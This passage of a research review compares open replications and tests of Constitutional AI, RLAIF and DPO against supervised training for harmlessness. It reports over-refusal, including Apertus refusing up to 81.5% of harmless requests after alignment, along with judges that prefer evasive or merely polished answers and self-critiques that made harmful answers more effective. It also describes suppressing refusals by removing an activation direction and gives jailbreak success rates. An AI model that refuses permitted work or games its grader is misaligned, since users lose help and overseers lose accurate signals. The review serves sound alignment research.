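The attack success rate comes from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts, although the paper's abstract attributes it to MT-Bench. The rate fell by 29 percentage points, or about 41% in relative terms. This is a considerable improvement for so little data, but the final model still gave harmful answers to two in five prompts.

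The first column gives scores for a model that had been through neither stage, and Zhang published no scores for the model after the supervised stage alone. So the supervised stage could have produced the entire 29-point drop or almost none of it.

The fall in helpfulness may be due to a lack of helpfulness data rather than the size of the model. Zhang did not report using ordinary helpful examples in either stage after the initial instruction tuning, and Kundu and colleagues' assistant also became less helpful without human helpfulness comparisons. Hugging Face mixed in all of UltraChat and saw no comparable drop in a model of similar size.

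Some replies from Zhang's model never properly ended. In one, the model kept repeating variations on "Have a great day! :)" and offers of further help. Zhang concluded that the model had learned the repetition from the supervised data, where many revisions contained strings of repeated emojis, and had extended it to whole sentences. The looping may also explain why MT-Bench scores fell so much more on the second turn, because a model whose first reply ends in repetition has to continue from that text.

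The diagnosis is plausible, but Zhang did not test it by training on clean revisions, and did not report whether the model already looped before DPO. If it did, comparing two of its own answers would have done little to stop the looping, since both might end in a loop.

Zhang called the problem "model collapse", a term for the deterioration of models trained repeatedly on model-generated text, and suggested that small models may be unable to improve themselves in this way. Zhang tested only one model of one size, which isn't enough to establish that. Hugging Face's 7-billion-parameter model learned from another small model's revisions without any reported looping. The Hugging Face team had also found unwanted text in its revisions, such as "sure, here is a revised response", and had written its own worked examples to prevent it.

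In Zhang's published example of a judgment, the user asks about the most effective bank robbers in history. One answer declines, saying the subject would take too much research, while the other warns that bank robbery is a serious crime. GPT-4o preferred the first. This is only one comparison, and the question hardly calls for a refusal, but Anthropic had found the same preference for evasive replies in its human labels. The attack success rate would not reveal this problem, because it counts evasive answers as safe.

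### How good are small models' revisions?

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) studied models' revisions of their own answers, without training on those revisions. They suppressed the tendency to refuse in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by removing a single direction from the models' internal activity. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them.

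The two Llama-based models removed much of the harm. The better one, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, eliminated it in several categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 improved much less, mostly because they failed to identify the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective for its harmful purpose.

Llama 3.1 tended to fail differently, often identifying the problem but then adding a warning and leaving the harmful content in place. Supervised training on such revisions would teach the model to give dangerous advice with a disclaimer, and pairing them with the originals for the reinforcement-learning stage would mark the same answers as preferred.

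These results may exaggerate the difference between model families, because removing refusals damaged some models more than others. Qwen 2.5's accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgments fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, barely above chance, while Llama 3.1's fell by less than one point. But the altered Qwen answered 77.4% of multiple-choice questions about ethics correctly. Chacón Menke and Tan concluded that the models still had much of the relevant knowledge but could not reliably use it in an open-ended critique, and that better prompts might help.

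Another remedy is to have a stronger model write the critiques and revisions. Bell and colleagues used the larger GPT-4.1 for this when making their supervised examples, and the model being trained wrote only the first drafts.

### Cleaning the data for Llama 3 8B

In *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* (2026), Zhang tried a more limited form of help, using GPT-4o-mini to remove repeated sentences, emojis, stray foreign characters and unfinished endings from the training text. Zhang told it not to add content or change how far an answer complied with a request, so it had to leave refusals as refusals.

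Zhang cleaned the revisions before the supervised stage, then cleaned both answers in each pair before GPT-4o judged them. The second pass matters because a model trained on clean text might still produce some repetition, which DPO could reinforce. Zhang used 9,844 training pairs, about twice as many as before.

The supervised loss fell from 2.06 to 1.73. By the end of DPO, the model ranked 67.6% of pairs the way GPT-4o had, and the entropy of its output, a measure of variety, had fallen only slightly. Zhang took this as evidence that the model had not collapsed.

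The training curve is weak evidence that the cleaning worked, because the original failure appeared in the text the model wrote, and a model can still end its replies badly when its training curve looks healthy. Zhang also wrote code to count repeated phrases and to run MT-Bench and a safety test on the models from both stages, but published no results from it. Those tests would show whether the cleaning worked and, for the first time with this setup, what DPO adds to the supervised model. Zhang would also need a run on the same number of uncleaned pairs to attribute any improvement to the cleaning.

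### Llama 3.2 3B with 42 pairs

*Constitutional AI from Base Models*, a 2026 blog post by an individual experimenter, directly compares a model before and after DPO. The pretrained Llama 3.2 3B was first trained for 500 steps on six helpful answers written by a person. It then answered further prompts and revised each answer four times using 18 principles. Finally, 500 steps of DPO trained it to prefer the revisions to the original answers.

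The experimenter repeated the training with ten random seeds and tested each model on 24 jailbreak prompts. The attack success rate was 88.75% before DPO and 87.92% after it, a difference of two answers out of 240. Helpfulness on ten harmless prompts went from 4.94 to 4.90 out of 5.

DPO used only 42 pairs, so 500 steps made about twelve passes through the data even at one pair per step. The model learned to rank between 80% and 100% of the pairs correctly, but it had probably memorised them. The experimenter reasonably attributed the lack of improvement to the small dataset. The results don't support the experimenter's other claim, that "SFT does the heavy lifting at small scale". The model labelled "SFT-only" was never trained on revised answers, and it failed on almost nine jailbreaks out of ten. It is closer to a model with neither stage than to SL-CAI.

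The experiment therefore tested DPO on revision pairs without the supervised stage, and found no effect at this tiny scale. An earlier run had reduced attack success by 50.3% on average, but the reduction ranged from 4% to 71% across eight seeds, and the experimenter later found faults in the code. Such faults used up half of the computing budget.

Cost helps explain why the replications are so small. The experimenter estimated about $24 for the run with 42 pairs, $500 to $600 for 10,000 pairs, and more than $8,000 for a dataset close to the size of Anthropic's. Hugging Face had about 12% as many pairs as the 182,831 AI-labelled pairs of 2022, and Zhang's first study had about 3%.

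### Reinforcement learning on fresh answers

NVIDIA's tutorial for its NeMo-Aligner training library covers the whole 2022 procedure on Mistral 7B, including a preference model and PPO on answers the model generates during training. The instruction-tuned Mistral generates the revisions, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B provides the feedback.

Some settings differ from Anthropic's; the starting KL penalty, for example, is 0.02, twenty times as large. But the design would allow a proper test of both stages, because it produces a separate SL-CAI model and keeps the helpfulness data that Zhang left out. The tutorial has no scores for either model. It repeats Anthropic's 2022 claim about the benefits of reinforcement learning and ends with code that asks the finished model how to hack a neighbour's wifi.

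Larger projects have moved on to other methods. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Constitutional AI has inspired many extensions, but few have documented clear improvements to training recipes. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes reinforcement learning on fresh answers, with a judge that is given a constitution. However, its supervised examples are not revisions but answers that gpt-oss-20b generated with the constitution in its prompt.

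The open Apertus models from Switzerland allow a stage-by-stage comparison at larger scale, though not of the 2022 method. Their developers wrote a charter of principles and measured how often a judge using it preferred a model's answers, adjusting for length. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 scored 33 after supervised fine-tuning and 34 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. DPO raised the score to 57, and a final stage raised it to 67.

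*Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that in that final stage, the model writes a fresh answer and a judge with the charter writes advice on improving it. The model assigns different probabilities to its answer after reading the advice, and training moves it towards those probabilities. This resembles the 2022 critique step, except that it happens after preference training and the model doesn't have to write a revision.

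The Apertus scores show that a model can improve a great deal after supervised fine-tuning, but the gain from DPO came with a large rise in over-refusal. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests after supervised fine-tuning and 81.5% after alignment, with most of the increase occurring during DPO. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. None of the small replications above tested for over-refusal on a comparable set of prompts, so their safety gains could conceal a similar problem.

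| Replication and model | Second-stage method | Training data | Result by stage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, Mistral 7B | DPO, revision against original | About 21,300 prompts per stage, plus general data | 10/10 safe after SFT and after DPO; 5/10 for both under jailbreak | Ten test prompts |
| Moodley and Kapros, SmolLM2 1.7B | DPO, revision against original | About 7,000 mixed records for SFT | No scores | No evaluation |
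| *Constitution or Collapse?*, Llama 3 8B | DPO, GPT-4o chooses between two answers | 10,000 revisions; 5,000 pairs | ASR 71% with neither stage, 42% with both | No scores after SFT alone |
| Zhang, Llama 3 8B with cleaned data | DPO, GPT-4o chooses between two answers | 9,844 pairs | Stable training in both stages | No held-out scores |
| *Constitutional AI from Base Models*, Llama 3.2 3B | DPO, revision against original | 6 helpful answers; 42 pairs | ASR 88.75% before DPO, 87.92% after | No SFT on revisions; too few pairs |
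| NVIDIA, Mistral 7B | Preference model and PPO, Mixtral as judge | Anthropic's red-team prompts and helpfulness comparisons | No scores | A tutorial without an evaluation |

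## Later tests of AI feedback against supervised training on harmlessness

Most of the open replications relied on small sets of test prompts or automatic judges. Researchers at Google, Meta and Tencent paid for human ratings, and each group compared a model trained on AI feedback with a supervised model. None of the supervised models had learned from critiques and revisions as SL-CAI did, so these studies are only indirect evidence of what Anthropic's second stage adds.

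### Google's harmlessness ratings

Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, relabel over 40,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness data. They then used reinforcement learning to train two assistants from the same version of the much smaller PaLM 2 XS, one against a preference model trained on the AI labels and the other against one trained on the human labels. The assistants therefore differ only in whether the labels came from PaLM 2 L or from people. This is a cleaner comparison than the one between RL-CAI and HH RLHF, whose starting models also differed.

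Human raters judged each answer separately as harmless or harmful, because many pairs of answers were too similar in safety to rank.

| Model | Answers rated harmless | Adjusted for answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 64% | 64% |
| RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

AI feedback cut harmful answers from 36% to 12%, while human feedback cut them to 24%. AI feedback's lead over both human feedback and the baseline was statistically significant.

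The main limitation is that the baseline, a general instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2 XS, had not been fine-tuned on revised answers or any other examples written for this task. The 24-point gain therefore measures what reinforcement learning adds to a model that has been through neither stage of Constitutional AI. A supervised stage like Anthropic's would probably have left fewer harmful answers to remove.

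The harmless rate also counts an evasive refusal as fully harmless. Lee and colleagues trained this assistant only on harmlessness and did not report how helpful it was. Their labelling prompt may have encouraged evasion. It gave two worked examples and asked which answer was more harmful, without including a constitution. In one example, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the less harmful answer is "I'm afraid that's not how it works, can you explain more?"

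AI labels produced the more harmless assistant, even though the preference model trained on them agreed with people slightly less often. This may be because the human labels were inconsistent. The 2025 review *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. A consistent labeler can give a clear training signal even if some of its preferences are wrong, but more labels from it won't correct those preferences.

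### A small model as its own judge

PaLM 2 L was much larger than the model it helped to train, so some of the gain may have come from its better judgment. To test this, Lee and colleagues repeated their summarisation experiment with PaLM 2 XS as the labeller. PaLM 2 XS matched human choices only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. Raters still preferred the resulting summariser to the supervised baseline in 68% of comparisons, not significantly less than the 71% with the larger labeller. Adjusted for length, both figures were 59%.

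A poor judge can be useful if its errors are mostly random, because a preference model trained on many of its labels averages out some of the errors. In this experiment, the preference model agreed with people 66.4% of the time, more often than the labels it was trained on. The test of the labels was also easier, because Lee and colleagues checked them only on pairs where the human raters had been confident.

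The team then removed the preference model altogether. In direct RLAIF, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The score is the average of the ten ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each:

s = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10)

If the judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is 7.1. The team rescaled this score to between −1 and 1 and used it as the reward. Unlike a preference model, the judge was not fitted to a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't go out of date as the assistant changes.

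With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, raters preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to those from ordinary RLAIF in 60% of comparisons, or 56% after adjustment for length. The test on helpful conversation showed that a model can improve by learning from its own ratings, since the judge was exactly the same model as the assistant before training, and raters preferred the trained assistant to it 66% of the time.

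Lee and colleagues did not test a same-size judge or direct RLAIF on harmlessness. A small model's errors about harm might be less random than its errors about summaries, and a study by Meta and the University of California suggests that they can be.

### Contrasting prompts

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) proposed reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, a way to make preference pairs without a judge. The model answers each prompt twice, once with a short note asking for a good answer and once with a note asking for a bad one. For harmlessness, one pair of notes was "(ethical response)" and "(unethical response)". The method always labels the answer written under the good note as better. The team then removes the notes, trains a preference model on the pairs and runs PPO as usual.

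The RLCD paper compared its method with context distillation and with RLAIF based on Anthropic's sixteen principles for comparing answers. Context distillation here meant fine-tuning only on answers generated from prompts that encouraged the desired behavior. It resembles the supervised stage of Constitutional AI without the critique and revision.

Every method trained the same pretrained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, so reinforcement learning replaced supervised fine-tuning in this study instead of following it. In one set of experiments, that model also generated the training data, including RLAIF's labels. In another, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA generated the data.

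The human raters and GPT-4 compared RLAIF and context distillation with RLCD, but not with each other. The human scores in each comparison add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. The table gives each method's harmlessness result against RLCD.

| Opponent of RLCD | Human score, 7B data | GPT-4 preference, 7B data | Human score, 30B data | GPT-4 preference, 30B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaMA | 3.56 | 17.2% | 3.41 | 21.1% |
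| RLAIF | 3.38 | 15.2% | 4.29 | 39.7% |
| Context distillation | 4.49 | 30.3% | 4.20 | 35.5% |

With data from the 7B model, RLCD beat RLAIF by 5.62 to 3.38 but only tied with context distillation, at 4.51 to 4.49. RLAIF did no better against RLCD than the untrained model did. Labelling pairs, fitting a preference model and running PPO seem to have produced no improvement that these raters could detect, while context distillation, which fine-tunes the model on its own better answers, helped a good deal.

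With data from the 30B model, RLCD scored 4.71 to RLAIF's 4.29 and 4.80 to context distillation's 4.20. Each human comparison covered 200 examples. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points, the standard error of the difference between two averages in the table would be about 0.2. The gap of 1.11 points between RLAIF and context distillation at 7B is much larger than that, but the gap of 0.09 at 30B could easily be due to chance.

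### A direct comparison points the other way

In a more direct test, reported in the appendix to *RLCD*, Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on Anthropic's human preference data and used it to score the final answers from every method.

| Method | Harmlessness reward, 7B data | Harmlessness reward, 30B data |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaMA | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| RLAIF | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Context distillation | 0.80 | 1.07 |
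| RLCD | 1.43 | 1.28 |

By this measure, RLAIF was better than context distillation at 7B and slightly worse at 30B, the opposite of the indirect results. At 7B, the reward gap implies that RLAIF would win roughly 58% of comparisons with context distillation, while GPT-4's choices imply only about 29%.

The human and GPT-4 results deserve more weight than the reward model's, because they agree with each other and the reward model learned from labels that favoured evasive answers. But comparing RLAIF with supervised training through their results against RLCD is also risky, because raters may have preferred RLCD to each method for different reasons. The study is therefore moderately good evidence that RLAIF with a 7B labeller did worse on harmlessness than supervised training, and it shows no clear winner with a 30B labeller.

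The results for helpfulness are clearer. With data from the 30B model, RLAIF scored 4.49 and context distillation scored 3.28 when each was compared with RLCD on helpfulness prompts. GPT-4 and the separate reward model also rated RLAIF much higher than context distillation. Length may explain some of the gap, since RLAIF's answers averaged 85 tokens and context distillation's averaged 38.

### Why the 7B labels failed

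On harmlessness, the preference model trained on labels from the 7B model agreed with human choices 35.6% of the time, and the one trained on labels from the 30B model agreed 45.7% of the time. Both are below the 50% expected from guessing. Averaging can't correct errors like these because they tend to go in the same direction, and reinforcement learning then rewards the wrong answers. The team also chose RLAIF's training settings using scores from RLAIF's own preference model, so bad labels could also lead to poor settings.

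Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the more harmful one. Some of the principles also include helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness. The human labels were also biased, so agreement with them below 50% doesn't prove that the AI labels were worse than chance.

Another experiment isolated the effect of the labels by keeping RLCD's answer pairs and having the RLAIF judge relabel them. GPT-4 preferred the original version to the relabeled one in 86.0% of harmlessness comparisons when the judge was the 7B model, and in 54.6% when it was the 30B model. Both versions used the same pairs, so the 7B judge's labels must have made the relabeled version worse.

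*Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, says that self-improvement requires good behaviour to be "easier to verify than to generate". The 7B LLaMA did not meet this condition. It could write a better answer when prompted by a note, but could not reliably recognise the better of two answers. Supervised training uses only the first ability, so a developer with a model like this would do better to focus on the supervised stage.

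When Yang and colleagues gave the 30B judge Anthropic's worked examples, the preference model's agreement with people on harmlessness rose to 57.0%. But the assistant trained on its scores gave almost the same reply to everything. For example, it told a user who had only mentioned flying from Los Angeles to Atlanta that it wasn't sure how to help. GPT-4 rated this assistant more harmless but less helpful than the one trained with RLCD. The team suspected that the worked examples focused too much on harmlessness, and that also training directly for helpfulness, as Anthropic had done, might prevent this.

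### Label noise between similar answers

RLAIF normally samples both answers from the same prompt, so they are often about equally good. In one example, a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. One answer suggests a tweet and the other a vaguer insult. Both help the user, yet the 7B judge estimated a 0.577 probability that the second was better. The judge was more confident than that for about 40% of its labels in the dataset.

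Yang and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model. Suppose that the quality of answers to a prompt follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The judge sees each answer's quality plus a random error with standard deviation e, and picks the answer that looks better. Under these assumptions, the probability of a correct label is:

1/2 + (1/π)·arctan(s/e)

| Spread of answer quality, relative to the judge's error | Correct labels |
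|---|---|
| Twice as large | 85% |
| Equal | 75% |
| Half as large | 65% |
| A quarter as large | 58% |

When the spread and the error were equal in a simulation by Yang and colleagues, only 52.8% of labels were correct for pairs whose quality differed by less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

A supervised stage that narrows the spread in quality between answers therefore also makes the labels less accurate. If it halves the spread and the judge stays the same, accuracy falls from 75% to 65%. So a more effective first stage requires a better judge if the second stage is to add much.

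RLCD avoids the problem by making the two answers differ more in quality. In the model, if the notes separate the average quality of the two answers by three standard deviations, about 98% of labels are correct. The real separation was evidently much smaller, since RLCD's harmlessness labels matched those of the reward model trained on human preferences 54% of the time with the 7B model and 60% with the 30B model, compared with 44% and 46% for RLAIF.

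Pushing answers too far apart also makes comparisons less informative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the standard statistical result that the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first answer wins. This product is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.02 when p is 0.98. The most informative pairs are therefore close ones that differ in many features, but they are useful only if the judge is strong enough to label them correctly.

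A model can also learn something from the contrast between two answers that it wouldn't learn from either alone. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested this with Llama 3.2 3B and the deliberately trivial goal of increasing the number of bold section headings in an answer. Supervised training on the preferred answers teaches the model to copy them, even if it could already do better. Training with DPO on the pairs increased the number of sections, even though both answers in each pair had fewer than the model already produced. If harmlessness works similarly, preference training could make a model better than its revised answers. The formatting test doesn't establish that, because a count of headings is far easier to extrapolate than good judgment about a dangerous request.

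### More wins but fewer satisfactory answers

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent started with a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned on answers from GPT models. GPT-3.5 labelled answers to 18,500 prompts, and the team trained a preference model on the labels and ran PPO. Reviewers compared the models' answers to 240 Chinese prompts in twelve categories, without knowing which model had written which answer.

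The model trained with this basic version of RLAIF had a win ratio of 58.13% against the supervised model, but the share of answers reviewers marked as satisfactory fell from 62.92% to 58.33%.

Both results can be true because a preference comparison shows only which answer is better, while a satisfactory answer has to meet a fixed standard of honesty, harmlessness and real help. Suppose the new model introduces a serious error into 5 of 100 answers and loses those comparisons. If it wins 58 of the other 95 by adding detail to answers that were already acceptable, it wins 58% overall while satisfying five fewer requests.

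The published examples fit this explanation. Both models answered $28.75 when asked for the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, and the new one won because it showed how it had calculated the tip. The new model also added a long commentary when asked for the next line of a classical poem, but the commentary described the poem inaccurately, and reviewers marked the answer unsatisfactory.

The fall in satisfaction amounts to 11 of 240 prompts, which by itself could be chance. But satisfaction fell further, to 54.58%, later in training. The average score on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding also dropped from 47.26 to 39.42 by the middle of training.

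The labels explain much of the decline. GPT-3.5 agreed with human reviewers on 78% of pairs for open questions, but on only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions. It tended to favour detailed, well-presented answers over correct ones, and reinforcement learning amplified that preference.

Harmlessness improved over the same period. On about 6,500 prompts designed to elicit toxic remarks about minority groups, the toxic share of answers fell from 1.84% (about 120 answers) before reinforcement learning to 0.76% (about 50) by the middle of training. The supervised model was already mostly harmless, so it resembles SL-CAI more closely than Google's baseline did. The result is some evidence that AI feedback can remove much of the harm that remains after supervised training, although an automatic classifier scored the answers and the prompts covered only one kind of harm.

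Li and colleagues then changed the labelling for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 first checked each final answer against a known solution, then compared the reasoning in the correct ones. Label accuracy rose to at least 80% in both categories. The resulting model satisfied reviewers on 65.00% of prompts and had a win ratio of 56.87% against the supervised model. "Hybrid" in the method's full name refers to this mixture of labelling procedures, though the 2025 review describes it as a mixture of human and AI feedback.

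For harmlessness, the team looked for cases where the supervised model still failed. They gave it 14,000 harmful prompts, filtered out the refusals, and used GPT-4 to identify about 1,000 harmful answers. The supervised model revised each one, and the revision became the preferred answer in a pair with the original. Hugging Face had also paired revisions with originals, but its original answers came from a model that had not yet been trained on revisions. The Tencent pairs concentrate on the mistakes that remain after supervised training. With these pairs, the lowest toxicity reached during training was 0.31%, compared with 0.61% for a version that used only the improved helpfulness labels. The best average score on the knowledge, mathematics and coding tests was slightly lower, at 47.51 instead of 47.80.

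## When supervised training on a stronger model's answers matches AI feedback

In Google's harmlessness experiment, PaLM 2 L judged pairs of answers but wrote none for the smaller model to imitate. Supervised training on PaLM 2 L's answers might have produced much of the same improvement without reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues, at Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute, tested this possibility on everyday instructions. Their results are the strongest challenge to the reinforcement-learning stage.

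### Teacher, critic and evaluator

Strong models such as GPT-4 have three roles in the study. The teacher writes the answers for SFT. The critic picks the better of two answers, as the feedback model does in Constitutional AI. The evaluator compares the finished model's answers with those of a reference model.

Developers of open models had often used GPT-3.5 as the teacher, because popular public datasets contained its answers, and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic. If a model improved after the feedback stage, the cause might have been the comparisons or just that the model was learning from GPT-4 for the first time.

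To separate these explanations, Sharma and colleagues used the same set of about 46,000 single-turn instructions from the public ShareGPT dataset throughout. ShareGPT already had answers from GPT-3.5, and the team collected new ones from GPT-4 and Claude. They then trained several pretrained models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek, in three ways.

| Training | Answers for SFT | Preference labels for DPO |
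|---|---|---|
| SFT on the weaker teacher | GPT-3.5, all prompts | None |
| SFT, then AI feedback | GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, the other 90% |
| SFT on the stronger teacher | GPT-4, all prompts | None |

The feedback version used only a tenth of the prompts for SFT because using all of them was barely better in a test with Llama 7B.

The final test was AlpacaEval, with 805 instructions and an older OpenAI model as the reference. GPT-4 was both critic and evaluator, with the same prompt for both roles. This should favour AI feedback, since DPO trains the model towards the same preferences used to score it.

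### What GPT-4's feedback added

When models were first fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, training on GPT-4's feedback often raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points, though Llama 7B gained much less. But supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers matched or beat this two-step training for every pretrained model. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

When the team used GPT-4 as the teacher in the feedback version too, that version did about as well as SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, or slightly worse. Sharma and colleagues concluded that AI feedback helps when the critic is better than the teacher, and that much of its apparent benefit had come from making up for weak SFT data.

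An answer from GPT-4 plausibly teaches more than a label, because a label records only which of two answers is better, while an answer gives the model hundreds of tokens to imitate. The pairs also matter, because each included one of the teacher's answers. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, it presumably rated its own answer higher most of the time, so DPO mainly taught the model to write more like GPT-4, which SFT had already done.

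The gain with GPT-3.5 as teacher is still important because it shows that judgments alone can teach a model a good deal when the judge is better than the model that wrote the answers. In that version, the model improved considerably without ever seeing an answer from GPT-4.

These experiments used DPO on fixed pairs of answers. In an appendix, the team trained Mistral 7B with PPO, which uses answers the model generates during training. With the best of five settings, PPO raised the win rate by 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO, and left it roughly 20 points below the win rate from SFT on GPT-4's answers. The team updated only a small set of added weights to save memory, and suspected that their limited computing budget explained the poor result. The result is therefore weak evidence against training on newly generated answers.

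### Why imitation can win

One possible explanation is that some pretrained models can't make much use of feedback. To test this, Sharma and colleagues swapped two models' preference data, training each on pairs built from the other's answers. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates.

| Model in training | Pairs from Llama 7B | Pairs from Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

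Changing the source of the pairs changed the result by 2.6 points, which could easily be noise because each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Changing the pretrained model changed the result by 23.5 points, so the choice of pretrained model seems to matter far more than which model's answers the critic compares. However, if the team built these pairs in the usual way, one answer in each pair came from GPT-3.5 in both cases, so the swap changed only the other answer.

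The team also used a toy bandit problem to illustrate how a lack of good answers can limit learning from feedback. A model chooses among 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. A strong teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile and a weak student's on the 40th. One model imitates 500,000 of the teacher's choices. For the other, a critic correctly labels the better answer in each of 500,000 pairs of the student's choices. The team fitted a reward to those labels and calculated the best model under the usual penalty for drifting from the student, with β = 0.1. The model trained on feedback improved on the student but remained well below the imitator.

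Some round numbers show why. Suppose the student's choices follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 places. Only about one choice in 30,000 reaches the 80th percentile, so the million choices in those pairs would include about 30 that good. Suppose also that the reward rises by the same amount, k, with each place in the ranking. The formula behind DPO multiplies the student's original probabilities by e^(r/β), which moves the centre of the bell curve by:

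k·s²/β

Here s is the standard deviation. If k is 0.025, the centre moves up 25 places to the 65th percentile, still 15 places below the teacher. With a standard deviation of 5, it would move up only about 6 places, while a standard deviation of 14 would take the student past the teacher. Lowering β would also allow a larger move, but in practice a weaker penalty makes errors in the fitted reward easier to exploit.

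This formula squares the variation in quality between a model's answers. If the supervised stage halves that variation, feedback can achieve only a quarter as much at the same β, even with a perfect judge.

But the bandit model underestimates how much a language model can learn. In a standard bandit, learning about one answer tells you nothing about the others, whereas a language model can learn what makes one answer better and apply that to other answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before further training, 56.1 after SFT on weaker models' preferred answers, and 64.5 after DPO on pairs of the weaker models' answers instead. In a larger experiment, training an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs from models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters worked as well as a standard recipe in which much stronger models wrote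 the answers and GPT-4o judged them.

So preference pairs don't always need answers better than the model can already write. But none of the eight benchmarks measured harmlessness, and Llama's gain was only 0.6 points.

### When one model both revises and judges

Constitutional AI has no stronger teacher. In the chain-of-thought version of RL-CAI, the same helpful RLHF model wrote the revisions and judged the pairs of responses, so it was both teacher and critic. Sharma and colleagues found little benefit from AI feedback in that case, but crowdworkers still rated RL-CAI clearly less harmful than SL-CAI.

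The two findings are compatible. In the Stanford and Toyota experiments, the student was much weaker than GPT-4, so it could gain a lot from imitating it. SL-CAI had learned from a model much like itself and probably had little to gain from more revisions. Any further gain from AI feedback then depended on whether the model, when judging answers, could catch mistakes it had missed when revising.

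Suppose SL-CAI gives a harmful answer 10% of the time on every prompt, because some of the revisions it was trained on were harmful. Further SFT on similar revisions would leave that rate about the same. If SL-CAI instead writes two answers to each prompt, both will be harmful in 1% of cases and exactly one will be harmful in 18%. If a judge picks the harmless answer in 90% of these mixed pairs, only 2.8% of the preferred answers will be harmful.

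| Judge's accuracy on mixed pairs | Preferred answers that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8% |
| 70% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 13.6% |

The judge only has to do better than chance on the mistakes that remain, even if it can't write better answers than the model in training. That may still be hard, because a model that overlooks a kind of harm when revising may also overlook it when judging. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA judge discussed earlier agreed with human harmlessness choices less than half the time.

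In Constitutional AI, the judge may detect what the reviser missed, because it compares two answers side by side and applies a newly sampled principle. Hugging Face's finding that SFT and DPO performed equally well doesn't test this, because the team used no judge.

A model can also notice a mistake without being able to fix it. In *RefCritic* (2025), critics fine-tuned to find errors in competition mathematics judged solutions much more accurately than models that criticised their own work, but revisions based on the critics' feedback were only marginally better. Reinforcement learning can still use such judgments, because it needs only a score and the model can find a better answer by trial and error. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes a way to use the written criticism too. A weaker model comments on a stronger model's answer, and training moves the stronger model towards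 what it would write after reading the comment.

Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that language models are often better at writing answers than at telling good ones from bad. People tend to be better at judging, since comparing two detailed answers takes much less effort than writing one, so the team warns against applying its conclusion to human feedback. They also make no claim about harmlessness and suggest that AI feedback might still be a cheap way to make models safer.

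### When feedback should help

Sharma and colleagues expected AI feedback to be useful if the pairs contained enough good answers and the labels were accurate. They had also found that the pretrained model must be strong enough to benefit. A formula from Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, connects the conditions on answers and labels. With some simplifying assumptions, a small step of reinforcement learning changes the true quality of a model's answers in proportion to:

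ρ·s_judge·s_true

Here s_true is how much the true quality of the model's answers to a prompt varies, s_judge is how much the judge's scores vary, and ρ is the correlation between quality and score. The judge can't help if all the answers are equally good or if its scores are unrelated to their quality. The formula holds only for small steps, and Ye and Benton found that longer training sometimes made answers worse even when the correlation was positive.

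Fresh answers should give the model more good examples to learn from, and they clearly beat fixed pairs in the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues. But the team didn't compare them with SFT on a stronger model's answers. Also, when a model was trained this way on ordinary user requests alone, its score on the Math500 problems fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

It is puzzling that fresh answers help when the reward model learned from the same fixed pairs, since they add no new human judgments. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that the two methods reach the same solution under idealised conditions. But when they trained summarisers both ways, using the same preference data, starting model and number of updates, fresh answers gave clearly better results. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, so the extra text alone doesn't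 seem to explain the improvement.

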